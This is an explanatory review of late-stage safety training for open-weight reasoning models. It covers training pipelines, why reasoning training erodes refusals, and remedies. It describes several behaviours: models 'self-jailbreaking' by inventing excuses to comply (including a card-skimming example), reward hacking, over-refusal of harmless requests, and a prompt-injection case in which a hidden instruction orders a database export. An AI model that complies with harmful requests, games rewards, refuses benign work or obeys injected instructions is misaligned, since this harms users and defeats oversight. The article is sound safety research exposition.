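# Adding Safety Late in the Training of Open Models

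## What is late-stage safety training?

Late-stage safety training is training meant to make a language model safer, done after the model has most or all of its capabilities. It typically trains the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help poisoning someone, and should not affect its other skills. Some developers do it as the last step before release. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), anyone with suitable hardware can do it too.

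Much of the research concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before their final answer. Developers build these models mainly for mathematics, coding and science, and often add safety training afterwards as a separate stage with its own data.

### How developers build an open model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published every stage of training. The details here come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and concern the 32-billion-parameter version.

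Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a body of text, about 5.5 trillion tokens in this case. Mid-training continues this prediction on a much smaller, selected collection to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics and code. Ai2 included some instructions and reasoning traces in its 100-billion-token mix, so the model had seen worked reasoning before it was trained to be a reasoning model. Further training on long documents increased the amount of text it can handle at once.

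Post-training then turns a text predictor into a model that responds to requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. SFT mainly changes the form of the output, teaching the model to answer and, if the examples include reasoning traces, to write one first.

Preference optimisation comes next, most often direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This contrast can teach a model things that imitation cannot. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on traces from another model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse, but the same traces became useful when paired with even worse ones.

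In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, a simple program can do the scoring. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Ai2 project, called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward only when a check confirms that its response is correct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of check: comparing the answer with a known one, executing the code, and testing a stated constraint. This stage mainly makes the model more reliable at tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness has no comparably simple test, which is one reason safety needs its own data and judges.

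Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another, can be used at several of these points. It passes on the other model's ways of responding along with some of its skill. Ai2 relied on it heavily for Olmo 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the reasoning traces and answers for the chat and safety prompts in the SFT data.

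### What "late" means

"Late" refers to where safety training falls in the order of training stages. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a two-stage pipeline in which reasoning training comes first and safety training starts from the finished reasoning model. The researchers skipped the first stage by downloading existing reasoning models, then ran SFT with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. With the shorter of their two datasets, this took about ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs. Ai2 needed roughly 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s to take Olmo 3 32B from the first token to a finished reasoning model. Late training need not be brief, but it often is, and much of its appeal comes from how little compute it needs.

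How to interpret the evidence depends on who does the training and what else happens at the same time. In the simplest case, a developer does safety training as the final stage of training its own model. Huang and colleagues modelled their pipeline on DeepSeek-R1, which had a second round of RL for helpfulness and harmlessness after its reasoning training. A developer in this position still has the original training data and can repeat an earlier stage if the result is disappointing.

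Many developers blend safety data into a capability stage instead. Of the 2,253,916 prompts in the SFT mix for Olmo 3 Think 32B, 86,224 were safety prompts, a little under 4 per cent. In Tülu 3 the share was about 12 per cent, and safety prompts appeared again in the preference data. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a pipeline of SFT and RL that optimises general ability and safety together. Blending is not strictly late training, because the model acquires skill and caution at the same time. It also makes the effect of the safety data harder to isolate, because there is no capable model trained without that data to compare with the final one, unless somebody trains one specially.

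An outside team can also add safety training to a model after its weights are released. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *ThinkSafe* with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a series of smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. An outside team usually has no access to the data that gave the model its abilities, so it cannot protect those abilities by mixing some of that data into the safety training.

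Some models combine early and late safety measures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company taught these two open-weight reasoning models to refuse illicit requests during post-training, the same broad phase in which they learned to reason and use tools. OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Filtering is an early measure meant to keep knowledge out of the model, whereas late training generally leaves the knowledge there and changes what the model does with it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) goes further than filtering and builds safety reflection into pretraining itself.

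### What the training aims at

Late-stage safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A model could do this by declining everything, so the training also has to preserve helpful answers to harmless requests, including those that look harmful at first glance. In reasoning models, the thinking process has to be safe too. Wang and colleagues write the output of such a model as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M receives a prompt x and context C and produces a thinking process T and an answer A. Both T and A can contain harmful material, so some methods train the thinking process directly. *Beyond SFT* (2025), for instance, presents a form of RL that rewards the model based on how its reasoning proceeds.

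Two invented requests show how these goals interact. One user asks how to kill a neighbour's dog without anyone finding out. Another asks how to kill a Python process that has stopped responding, which is an everyday programming question. A model that has just finished capability training may well treat both as problems to solve. In its trace for the first request, it would compare poisons and consider what a vet could detect, and it would then give a plan in its answer. For the second, it would recall the right command in its trace and explain it in its answer.

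The trainer assembles examples of both kinds. The trainer pairs the request about the dog with a trace identifying animal cruelty and an attempt at concealment, followed by a refusal and perhaps a suggestion for settling a dispute over barking. The request about the Python process gets an ordinary helpful response. If the training works, the model makes the same distinction in requests it has never seen, and the programmer gets the same help as before.

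This training could fail in two ways. The model may learn to refuse the programmer just because the request contains the word "kill". Or it may refuse to help poison the dog, but only after naming a suitable poison in its trace. That refusal is little use when whoever runs the model can read the trace.

The trainer also decides what counts as harmful, and people will disagree about that. Huang and colleagues asked the reasoning model s1.1-32B for "the f word" in Spanish. After a trace of more than 700 words, the model gave the verb and explained it, which they counted as a violation. But a language learner could reasonably ask the same question, and a good dictionary would include the word. After safety training on SafeChain, a public dataset of safety examples with long traces, the model still offered vulgar words but no longer gave the right one. This is only one example, and the request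 was mild, but it illustrates how training could make a model worse at answering without making it decline.

### Some working vocabulary

The programmer ran into what researchers call over-refusal, which is when a model declines a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Lee and colleagues measure it by counting how often the model refuses the benign prompts in XSTest, a test set built for this purpose.

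Researchers usually measure how a model handles harmful requests by its harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests to which it gives a harmful response. Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers generally use a model, called a safety grader, to judge them. Huang and colleagues asked each model they tested 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model from the BeaverTails project to label the answers. Graders can also filter training data. Lee and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on candidate training responses and kept only those it classified as safe. A team that used the same grader for both jobs would have trouble spotting the grader's mistakes, because they would affect both the training data and the final score.

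LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust every weight, whereas LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scaling factor and A and B are two thin matrices. Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting Lee and colleagues chose, A and B together hold about 262,000, or 1.6 per cent as many. This restriction is intended to preserve more of what the model learned in earlier training.

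KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q over possible responses y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all the responses. Suppose a model used to comply with a certain request half the time and decline it half the time, and after training it declines in nine cases out of ten. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Had nothing changed, it would be zero.

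Researchers use KL divergence to describe how much a model has changed and, in many forms of RL, as a penalty to keep the model from changing too much. It does not measure whether the change was an improvement. A large divergence on a harmful request may be what the trainer wants. On a mathematics problem it is a warning sign, because safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability, a loss that Huang and colleagues call the safety tax.

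### Why open weights matter

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) named Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models in August 2026, not far behind the best American models. The safety of open-weight models therefore now concerns powerful systems.

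When a company serves a model only through its own website or programming interface, it can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts. Nobody can guarantee these protections when the model runs on someone else's computer. OpenAI acknowledges that businesses deploying its gpt-oss models will sometimes have to add safeguards to match those in its hosted products, and that it cannot revoke access after release. The behaviour trained into the weights may then be the only protection against harmful answers. Users can also train that behaviour away, using the same access to the weights that allows others to add safety training.

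The same access helps outside researchers, who can apply a late safety stage themselves, vary the data or the method, and compare the model before and after. They can do more with a fully open model, which comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Ai2 published a checkpoint from each major milestone for Olmo 3, according to its release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025). Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) includes the example of an independent study by Arb Research and several universities, which used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress.

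This difference affects when an outsider can add safety. An outsider who has only the final weights can add it only late, as with Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba released without its base model. With a fully open model, the outsider can restart training from an earlier point. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on a given text, restarted training of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the end of its first pretraining stage. It restored the saved state of the training algorithm, replaced some of the data, and reran mid-training, SFT, DPO and RL. Someone could use the same procedure to study safety by adding a set of safety examples during mid-training in one copy of a model and at the very end in another, then comparing the two.

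## Why do models become less safe during capability training?

Many models that need late safety training have had safety training before. A developer often makes a reasoning model by taking an instruct model, which has already learned to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and training it further on mathematics, science or code. None of that data is harmful, yet the new model often complies with requests that the instruct model refused. The cause matters for late training because refusal behavior should be easier to restore if the model still retains what it learned than if that learning has been lost.

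### How much safety models lose

The evidence is clearest for SFT. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared nine open reasoning models with their non-reasoning predecessors on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The predecessors gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60 and 95 per cent. One of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on only 1,000 worked problems in science, mathematics and puzzles, and it gave harmful answers to 80.2 per cent. However, the threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low. A GPT-5 grader scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted, including for a mostly unhelpful answer with one non-trivial detail.

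Studies using other graders and test sets also found large rises in harmful responses. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training raised the harmful-response rate by 43.7 points. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful prompts. The harmful-response rate rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model.

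Zhu and colleagues also found models that did not become more harmful. Two training runs slightly lowered the harmfulness rate of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The rate also fell in Google's Gemma 3 4B (12.7 to 5.0 per cent) and Mistral's Ministral 3 3B (34.0 to 30.7 per cent), although both got worse at competition mathematics. Loss of safety is common, but it depends on the model and the training recipe.

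Distillation often consists of SFT on a stronger model's traces. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) provides a fairly clean comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it by distilling R1. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9 to 46.0 per cent on AIR-Bench, which covers risks named in regulations and company policies, and from 70.4 to 43.2 per cent on requests to misuse a code interpreter.

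The smaller R1-Distill models are weaker evidence of erosion, because some were built from models that weren't very safe to begin with. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as lacking a safety-aligned starting point. For example, DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that does badly on safety tests even before distillation.

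The broadest audit so far, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), compared instruct models with reasoning models made by SFT, RL and distillation. Its most striking result, a fall in the safety score from 80 to 20 per cent, compares instruct models with distilled ones only. The paper reports other measures for each training method. With a neutral system prompt, the average toxicity score was 17.7 per cent for the instruct models, 41.9 after SFT, 31.4 after RL and 20.3 after distillation. Under jailbreak prompts that named no particular group, stereotyped responses rose from 1.8 per cent to 6.9 after SFT, 11.2 after RL and 8.8 after distillation.

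Some changes were towards refusal instead of compliance. The SFT models declined to answer 82.7 per cent of harmless questions about whether an act was wrong, up from 0.5 per cent. A model that writes more toxic text and also refuses harmless questions looks generally damaged, not just less cautious.

RL has had mixed effects on safety. DeepSeek made R1 from its V3 model using both SFT and RL. Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer than V3 on AIR-Bench (51.6 against 38.8 per cent safe responses) but much less safe with the code interpreter (49.6 against 82.2). R1's final training round included harmlessness, which may explain the gain on AIR-Bench. One of Yong and Bach's nine models, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, was trained to reason with RL alone, and it too became far more harmful.

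### Forgetting

The simplest explanation is that capability training overwrites the model's learned refusals. A model uses many of the same weights for mathematics and for refusing, so an update that improves one can weaken the other. A mathematics dataset contains no harmful requests, so nothing in it restores the refusals. Training can also weaken ordinary skills in this way. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), SFT on another model's outputs lowered a model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 87.6 to 83.6 per cent.

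Kini and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far reasoning training moved 1.5-billion-parameter models from an instruct model. On harmless ethics questions, the divergence was 19 for the RL model, 27 for the distilled model and 410 for the SFT model. The earlier step from pretrained model to instruct model had produced a divergence of about 9. SFT models also had some of the worst results in the audit, as we would expect if forgetting makes models less safe.

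This evidence is indirect, because long traces inflate the measured divergence. The divergence of a whole response is the divergence of its trace plus the average divergence of the answer given that trace. An average difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 300 over 3,000 tokens, even if every harmful request still ends in a refusal. Drift also did not correspond to harm on the toxicity prompts. The RL and distilled models had drifted about equally far (346 and 357), yet average toxicity rose by nearly 14 points with RL and by less than 3 with distillation. These cases are also not independent, because the RL model, DeepScaleR, is a distilled model that was then trained with RL.

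Work on individual neurons gives firmer support to the forgetting explanation. Zhu and colleagues build on a study by Yan and colleagues, who found that some neurons are involved in both reasoning and safety. Deactivating them made a model more harmful and worse at reasoning. If the two abilities share neurons, training one could easily damage the other.

### Masking

A model may instead keep an internal tendency to refuse that no longer influences its answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for this tendency with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probe to predict whether the model would refuse, then applied it at every position in the reasoning trace.

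In poorly aligned models, including some of the R1-Distill series, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the trace and levelled off near the value seen in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens of the trace, just before the answer. Yin and colleagues attributed the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling about 3 per cent of the heads brought the harmful-response rate below 10 per cent. Cutting the trace short also increased refusals.

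The probe may have learned to detect harmful topics rather than refusals, because its training examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary chats. But disabling the heads changed the model's behaviour, and that result does not depend on what the probe detects. Li and colleagues also report that removing neurons tied to reasoning brought refusals back, whereas removing random neurons did not.

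Zhu and colleagues used two probes, one for whether a request was harmful and one for whether the model would refuse it. After reasoning training, the harmfulness probe was still about 98 per cent accurate, but the refusal probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The models still represented the harm, but their activations at the end of the prompt no longer indicated whether they would refuse. One possible reason is that refusal now depends on what the model writes in its reasoning trace.

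### Self-jailbreaking

A jailbreak is normally a user's trick for getting round a model's safety training, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction. Yong and Bach studied the traces of reasoning models and found the models making similar excuses without the user suggesting them, which they called self-jailbreaking.

In one example, a user asks s1.1-7B for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. The model notes in its trace that this is a serious crime. It then suggests that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though the request doesn't mention this, and its answer describes recruiting an insider to help install card skimmers. Other traces include assumptions that the question is hypothetical, educational or for a story, or speculation about a legal exception.

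These excuses do not obviously come from the training data. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 problems behind s1.1 for common ones, including "maybe the user", "hypothetical" and "fiction", and found none. The models tested could also still recognise harm, classifying 95 to 99 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe when asked directly.

The researchers counted the excuses by having GPT-5 label each sentence of a trace, and they checked its labels against 250 traces they had annotated by hand. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful responses, depending on the model. In more than 85 per cent of these cases, the trace had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The other 40 to 80 per cent of harmful responses had no excuse in the trace, so self-jailbreaking cannot be the whole explanation.

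Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses had any effect. They used contrasting system prompts to find two directions in the model's activations, one associated with complying and one with perceiving a request as harmful. In 102 hand-checked cases, they scored the activations along both directions before and after each self-jailbreaking sentence. On average, such a sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, both scores barely changed. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harmfulness after an excuse led to more refusals.

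The excuses therefore seem to cause some of the compliance. But s1.1-7B already scored much higher on compliance than its Qwen predecessor at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning trace. Reasoning training had made compliance more likely before any excuses appeared, which forgetting or masking could explain, and the excuses then made it more likely still.

Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that the trace contributes to the loss of safety. After reasoning training, their 7-billion-parameter model wrote a marked-off trace for 60 per cent of the harmful prompts. It gave harmful answers in 39.2 per cent of those cases, compared with 4.2 per cent when it wrote no trace. The 14-billion-parameter model almost never wrote one, and its safety did not decline. The smaller model may have written traces mainly for prompts it would have answered anyway, so the gap may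 not be entirely due to the trace.

Yong and Bach started again from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the reasoning training with a few safety examples mixed in, each with a trace that reasoned about safety policies. Fifty examples were enough to cut the harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2 to 4.9 per cent, with no loss on two reasoning benchmarks. The rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, fell from 90.7 to 19.7 per cent. About 37 per cent of the new model's safe responses still had an excuse in the trace, so the training mostly stopped excuses from leading to compliance. Because the examples were added during capability training, the result does not show that 50 examples would repair a finished model.

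### When reinforcement learning preserves safety

An Amazon study, by Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argues that RL with verifiable rewards need not make a model less safe. The training combines the reward with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. It maximises

E[reward] − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model),

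where β sets the strength of the penalty. The argument treats each response as following one of a fixed set of paths, and assumes that every path r has a fixed chance of success g(r) and a fixed chance of being safe s(r). The best possible new model then gives each path the probability

p_new(r) = p_ref(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. RL therefore reweights what the model could already do, in favour of paths that succeed. Writing w(r) for exp(g(r)/β), the resulting change in safety is the covariance of s and w under the reference model, divided by the average of w. If success and safety are statistically independent, the change is zero.

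Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90 per cent of the time. A checker that rewards only correct mathematics answers gives refusing and complying the same reward, so the model still refuses 90 per cent of the time. If a badly designed checker instead rewards any response that offers a solution, complying earns 1 and refusing earns 0. Refusals then fall to about 77 per cent with β at 1, and almost disappear with β at 0.1. The refusal rate therefore stays the same only if the reward favours neither refusing nor complying with harmful requests.

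The proof also depends on treating each prompt separately. Its formula describes a model that can change its answers to mathematics prompts without changing its responses to any others. Real models share weights across prompts, and forgetting would occur through those shared weights. The proof therefore rules out one cause of safety erosion, a reward that favours unsafe responses, but not interference between tasks, which the experiments must test.

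Cho and colleagues used five sets of harmful prompts to test models before and after training. On average, RL lowered the harmful-response rate by 3.2 points, and SFT raised it by 24.8. The table gives their results on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, and scores on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition.

| Starting model | Reasoning training | Harmful responses, before → after (%) | AIME 2024, before → after (%) |
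|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL | 9.9 → 15.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | 13.3 → 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | 13.3 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL | 14.3 → 17.1 | 10.0 → 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | RL | 26.1 → 28.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 62.6 → 52.6 | 8.6 → 24.0 |

RL clearly did less damage to safety than SFT, but the average makes it look better than it was. The large safety improvement came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was not very safe to begin with. The 32-billion instruct model, which started out the safest, became noticeably more harmful on this set. Its AIME score also rose by the equivalent of only one problem, while the SFT models gained 12 or more, so part of the safety difference may simply reflect how much each model changed. The two 7-billion models whose scores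 did improve a lot under RL had not been through the instruct model's safety training, so their results provide little evidence about whether RL preserves it.

There is still good reason to expect RL to harm safety less than SFT, because RL makes some of the model's own responses more likely, whereas SFT on another model's traces trains it towards text that it would rarely have written. *Soft-SVeRL* found the same contrast in ordinary skills, where SFT lowered the MATH-500 score and RL raised it to 89.6 per cent. A model distilled from R1 also learns to write long traces as R1 does, and these make masking and self-jailbreaking possible. An instruct model given only a short RL run may never learn to write such long traces. The KL penalty probably explains less of the difference, because Cho and colleagues set its coefficient β at only 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for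 the 7-billion-parameter ones.

### Penalising the drift

If training erodes safety by moving a model's activations in a particular direction, a developer could penalise that movement as it happens. Zhu and colleagues proposed this in August 2026 as the safety-direction penalty. They took 520 harmful requests, paired each with a refusal and a compliant response, and recorded the original model's activations for both. The average difference between the two gives a safety direction Ŝ at each layer. During reasoning training, the displacement at a layer is

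d = (h_new − h_original) · Ŝ,

where h stands for the activations on the same input. The training adds 0.5 times the average of d² over selected layers to the usual SFT loss. The model can change freely in other directions, and the training data needs no safety examples.

| Model | Harmful responses, HEx-PHI (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 10.0 | 29.7 | 4.2 |
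| 3B, ordinary SFT | 20.3 | 28.6 | 5.8 |
| 3B, SFT with penalty | 10.0 | 25.9 | 3.8 |
| 7B, original | 13.3 | 33.3 | 10.4 |
| 7B, ordinary SFT | 25.3 | 35.7 | 10.8 |
| 7B, SFT with penalty | 11.3 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

The penalty kept both models about as safe as they were originally, but the penalised 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points lower on GPQA than the one trained normally. Some of that gap may be noise, since it comes from a single run of 448 questions. A bigger limitation is that ordinary SFT barely improved these models' reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty would preserve safety while allowing a large gain in reasoning.

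The results were also sensitive to the choice of layers. In the 3-billion model, penalising seven layers left the harmful-response rate at 18.7 per cent because the displacement persisted in later layers, so the researchers had to extend the penalty to 14. In the 7-billion model, extending it from five layers to nine brought the rate back up from 11.3 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers used HEx-PHI results to decide whether to widen the penalty and then reported safety on the same prompts, so the final figures may be somewhat better than they would be on new prompts.

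The penalty also kept the two models safe in different ways. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote a trace for every harmful prompt but complied far less often after writing one. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly stopped writing traces for these prompts, and when it did write one, it was as likely to comply as before. For the larger model, the penalty came closer to turning off reasoning on harmful prompts than to making that reasoning safe.

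### What each explanation predicts for a late pass

If capability training has overwritten the refusals, late safety training has to teach them again. It would need examples from many areas of harm, because the model would have no general refusal behaviour left. Where reasoning and safety share neurons, this training should also weaken reasoning somewhat.

If the refusals are only masked, a small amount of safety training should restore them broadly, even for kinds of harm that its examples don't cover. This fits what Yin and colleagues found when they fine-tuned finished reasoning models on the examples where the predicted chance of refusal fell most sharply at the end of the reasoning trace. Training on less than 2 per cent of a safety dataset worked about as well as training on all of it.

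Self-jailbreaking makes the content of the examples more important than their number. A trace that considers the innocent reading and still declines shows the model how to handle an excuse, which a bare refusal does not. A user could still supply a more persuasive excuse than any in the training data. The 19.7 per cent that remained on WildJailbreak after Yong and Bach's remedy is consistent with that.

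Even if a few examples are enough to restore refusals, the old refusals may not have survived reasoning training, since a model that had never learned to refuse might also learn from so few. A better test would be to apply the same small amount of late safety training to two models with the same reasoning training, only one of which had learned to refuse beforehand. If reasoning training masks refusals, the model that had already learned them should start refusing again much sooner than the other model learns to. If reasoning training erases them completely, both models should need about the same amount of safety training.

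## What do developers of open models do in practice?

Capability training can erode a model's refusals, so developers have to decide when to train for safety. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmlessness only in the last few hundred steps of its RL. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained general skills first, then trained general skills and safety together. NVIDIA included safety data in three successive stages of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, trained two smaller NVIDIA models for safety after NVIDIA had released them.

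### Safety at the end of reasoning training

R1 came out in January 2025. Newer models have overtaken it, but its training sequence is well documented, and many later safety experiments use R1 or its distilled versions. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, in which the company applied RL directly to a pretrained model. The company rewarded only correct answers and putting the reasoning between the right tags, so no part of the reward concerned harm. This training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

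DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran RL on reasoning tasks. Next it sampled responses, kept the good ones, and used them for another round of SFT together with non-reasoning data such as writing tasks. A second round of RL was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while further improving its reasoning.

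In that second round, a separate model, called a reward model, scored responses for safety. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the whole response, including the trace, whereas the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final text for the user. A refusal to help poison a dog could therefore still score badly if the name of a suitable poison appeared in the trace.

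The round lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400. If each step covered 32 questions, as in the first round of RL, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, divided among safety, helpfulness and reasoning. DeepSeek kept this part short because it found that longer training on such rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores without getting better.

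*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. It called this unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. That description is consistent with the 106,000 labelled responses, because they were used to train the scorer. R1 learned from the scorer only during the short final stretch of RL.

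Results on FORTRESS, a benchmark for national security and public safety risks, fit this account. The benchmark calculates a model's risk score from 500 dangerous prompts and its over-refusal score from 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. Both scores are out of 100, and lower is better. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* reports that R1 had the highest risk score of the models in the original evaluation, at 78.05, and the lowest over-refusal score, at 0.06. R1 rarely refused the harmless prompts because it rarely refused anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near the other extreme, with 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2, so a model could avoid most of the risk without refusing harmless prompts nearly as often as Claude did.

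### Capability first, then both together

Shanghai AI Laboratory used a similar order to train SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model for text and images built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. The lab first used SFT to teach the model to write long reasoning traces. It then ran RL in two stages, the first for general capability alone and the second for safety, values and general capability together (*SafeWork-R1*, Shanghai AI Lab, 2025).

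The lab had noticed that models tend to become less safe when trained further on complex tasks, so it put safety training after the hardest capability training. It kept general tasks in the mix so that the safety tasks, which it considered simpler, would not overwrite the model's skill at long chains of reasoning. It also expected a more capable model to understand risky prompts better and so respond to them more safely.

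The evidence on SFT in the previous section supports the worry about forgetting. The hope that capability helps safety has less support. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested recognised almost all the harmful requests as harmful when asked, but complied with most of them anyway. Better understanding may help only once a model has also learned to act on it.

Two more rounds of RL followed. The first encouraged shorter reasoning, because the lab had found that reasoning models' traces were safe less often than their answers. The lab applied the length preference to general tasks and kept ordinary RL for the safety and value prompts. The last round taught the model to search for information and judge how confident to be in its answer. Its objective covered accuracy and confidence but not harm, so by the lab's reasoning it might have made the model somewhat less safe.

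SafeWork-R1 improved on its starting model by an average of 46.54 per cent on safety benchmarks and 13.45 per cent on seven general ones. The starting model had not had the long-reasoning training, which could have raised general ability enough to hide a modest loss from the safety training. The lab also scored checkpoints during training and reports that safety and capability rose together. Testing whether the order made a difference would require training a second model on the same data with safety first.

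### Safety spread over several stages

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, in June 2026. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026), NVIDIA made safety one part of SFT, then of RL, and then of a final round of distillation, rather than giving it a separate stage.

The SFT data included about 135,000 safety examples. A third of them were English examples that NVIDIA had already used for a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Super. NVIDIA translated these into six other languages, translated the results back into English, and discarded the 10 to 15 per cent whose meaning had changed too much. It then kept about 15,000 examples in each language. The mathematics, programming and chip-design sets for the same stage contained about 8.4 million examples, so safety accounted for less than 2 per cent of what NVIDIA had collected.

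RL then covered about fifteen kinds of task in a single stage, including safety, software engineering and long documents. NVIDIA reports that as the number of tasks grows, each one contributes fewer samples to a training batch and has less influence on the model. To counter this, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teacher models and distilled them into the main one.

In this form of distillation, the main model writes its own response, and the relevant teacher evaluates every token of it. The training signal for a token is

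log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token),

which is positive if the teacher would have been more likely to write that token and negative if it would have been less likely. NVIDIA ran the process twice, and the second run included a teacher for what it calls agentic safety.

That teacher deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a support ticket that contains an order to export the customer database. NVIDIA had one model keep rewriting the hidden instruction until another model obeyed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. An attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen details, which a simple program can check. Suppose the main model gives the token that starts the forbidden export a probability of 20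 per cent, and the teacher gives it 1 per cent. The signal for that token is log(0.01/0.2), or about −3, which pushes the main model strongly away from it.

None of the specialists covered direct harmful requests. For areas without a specialist, NVIDIA used the post-RL model as the teacher. This presumably kept the model's refusals of such requests about the same, while the other teachers changed its behaviour elsewhere.

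NVIDIA describes its safety training in some detail, but it is hard to tell how well any of it worked. The main comparison with six other open models covers agentic work, reasoning, instruction following, long documents and languages, but includes no safety benchmark. The table of results from SFT through both rounds of distillation has eleven benchmarks, none of which measures refusals or resistance to prompt injection.

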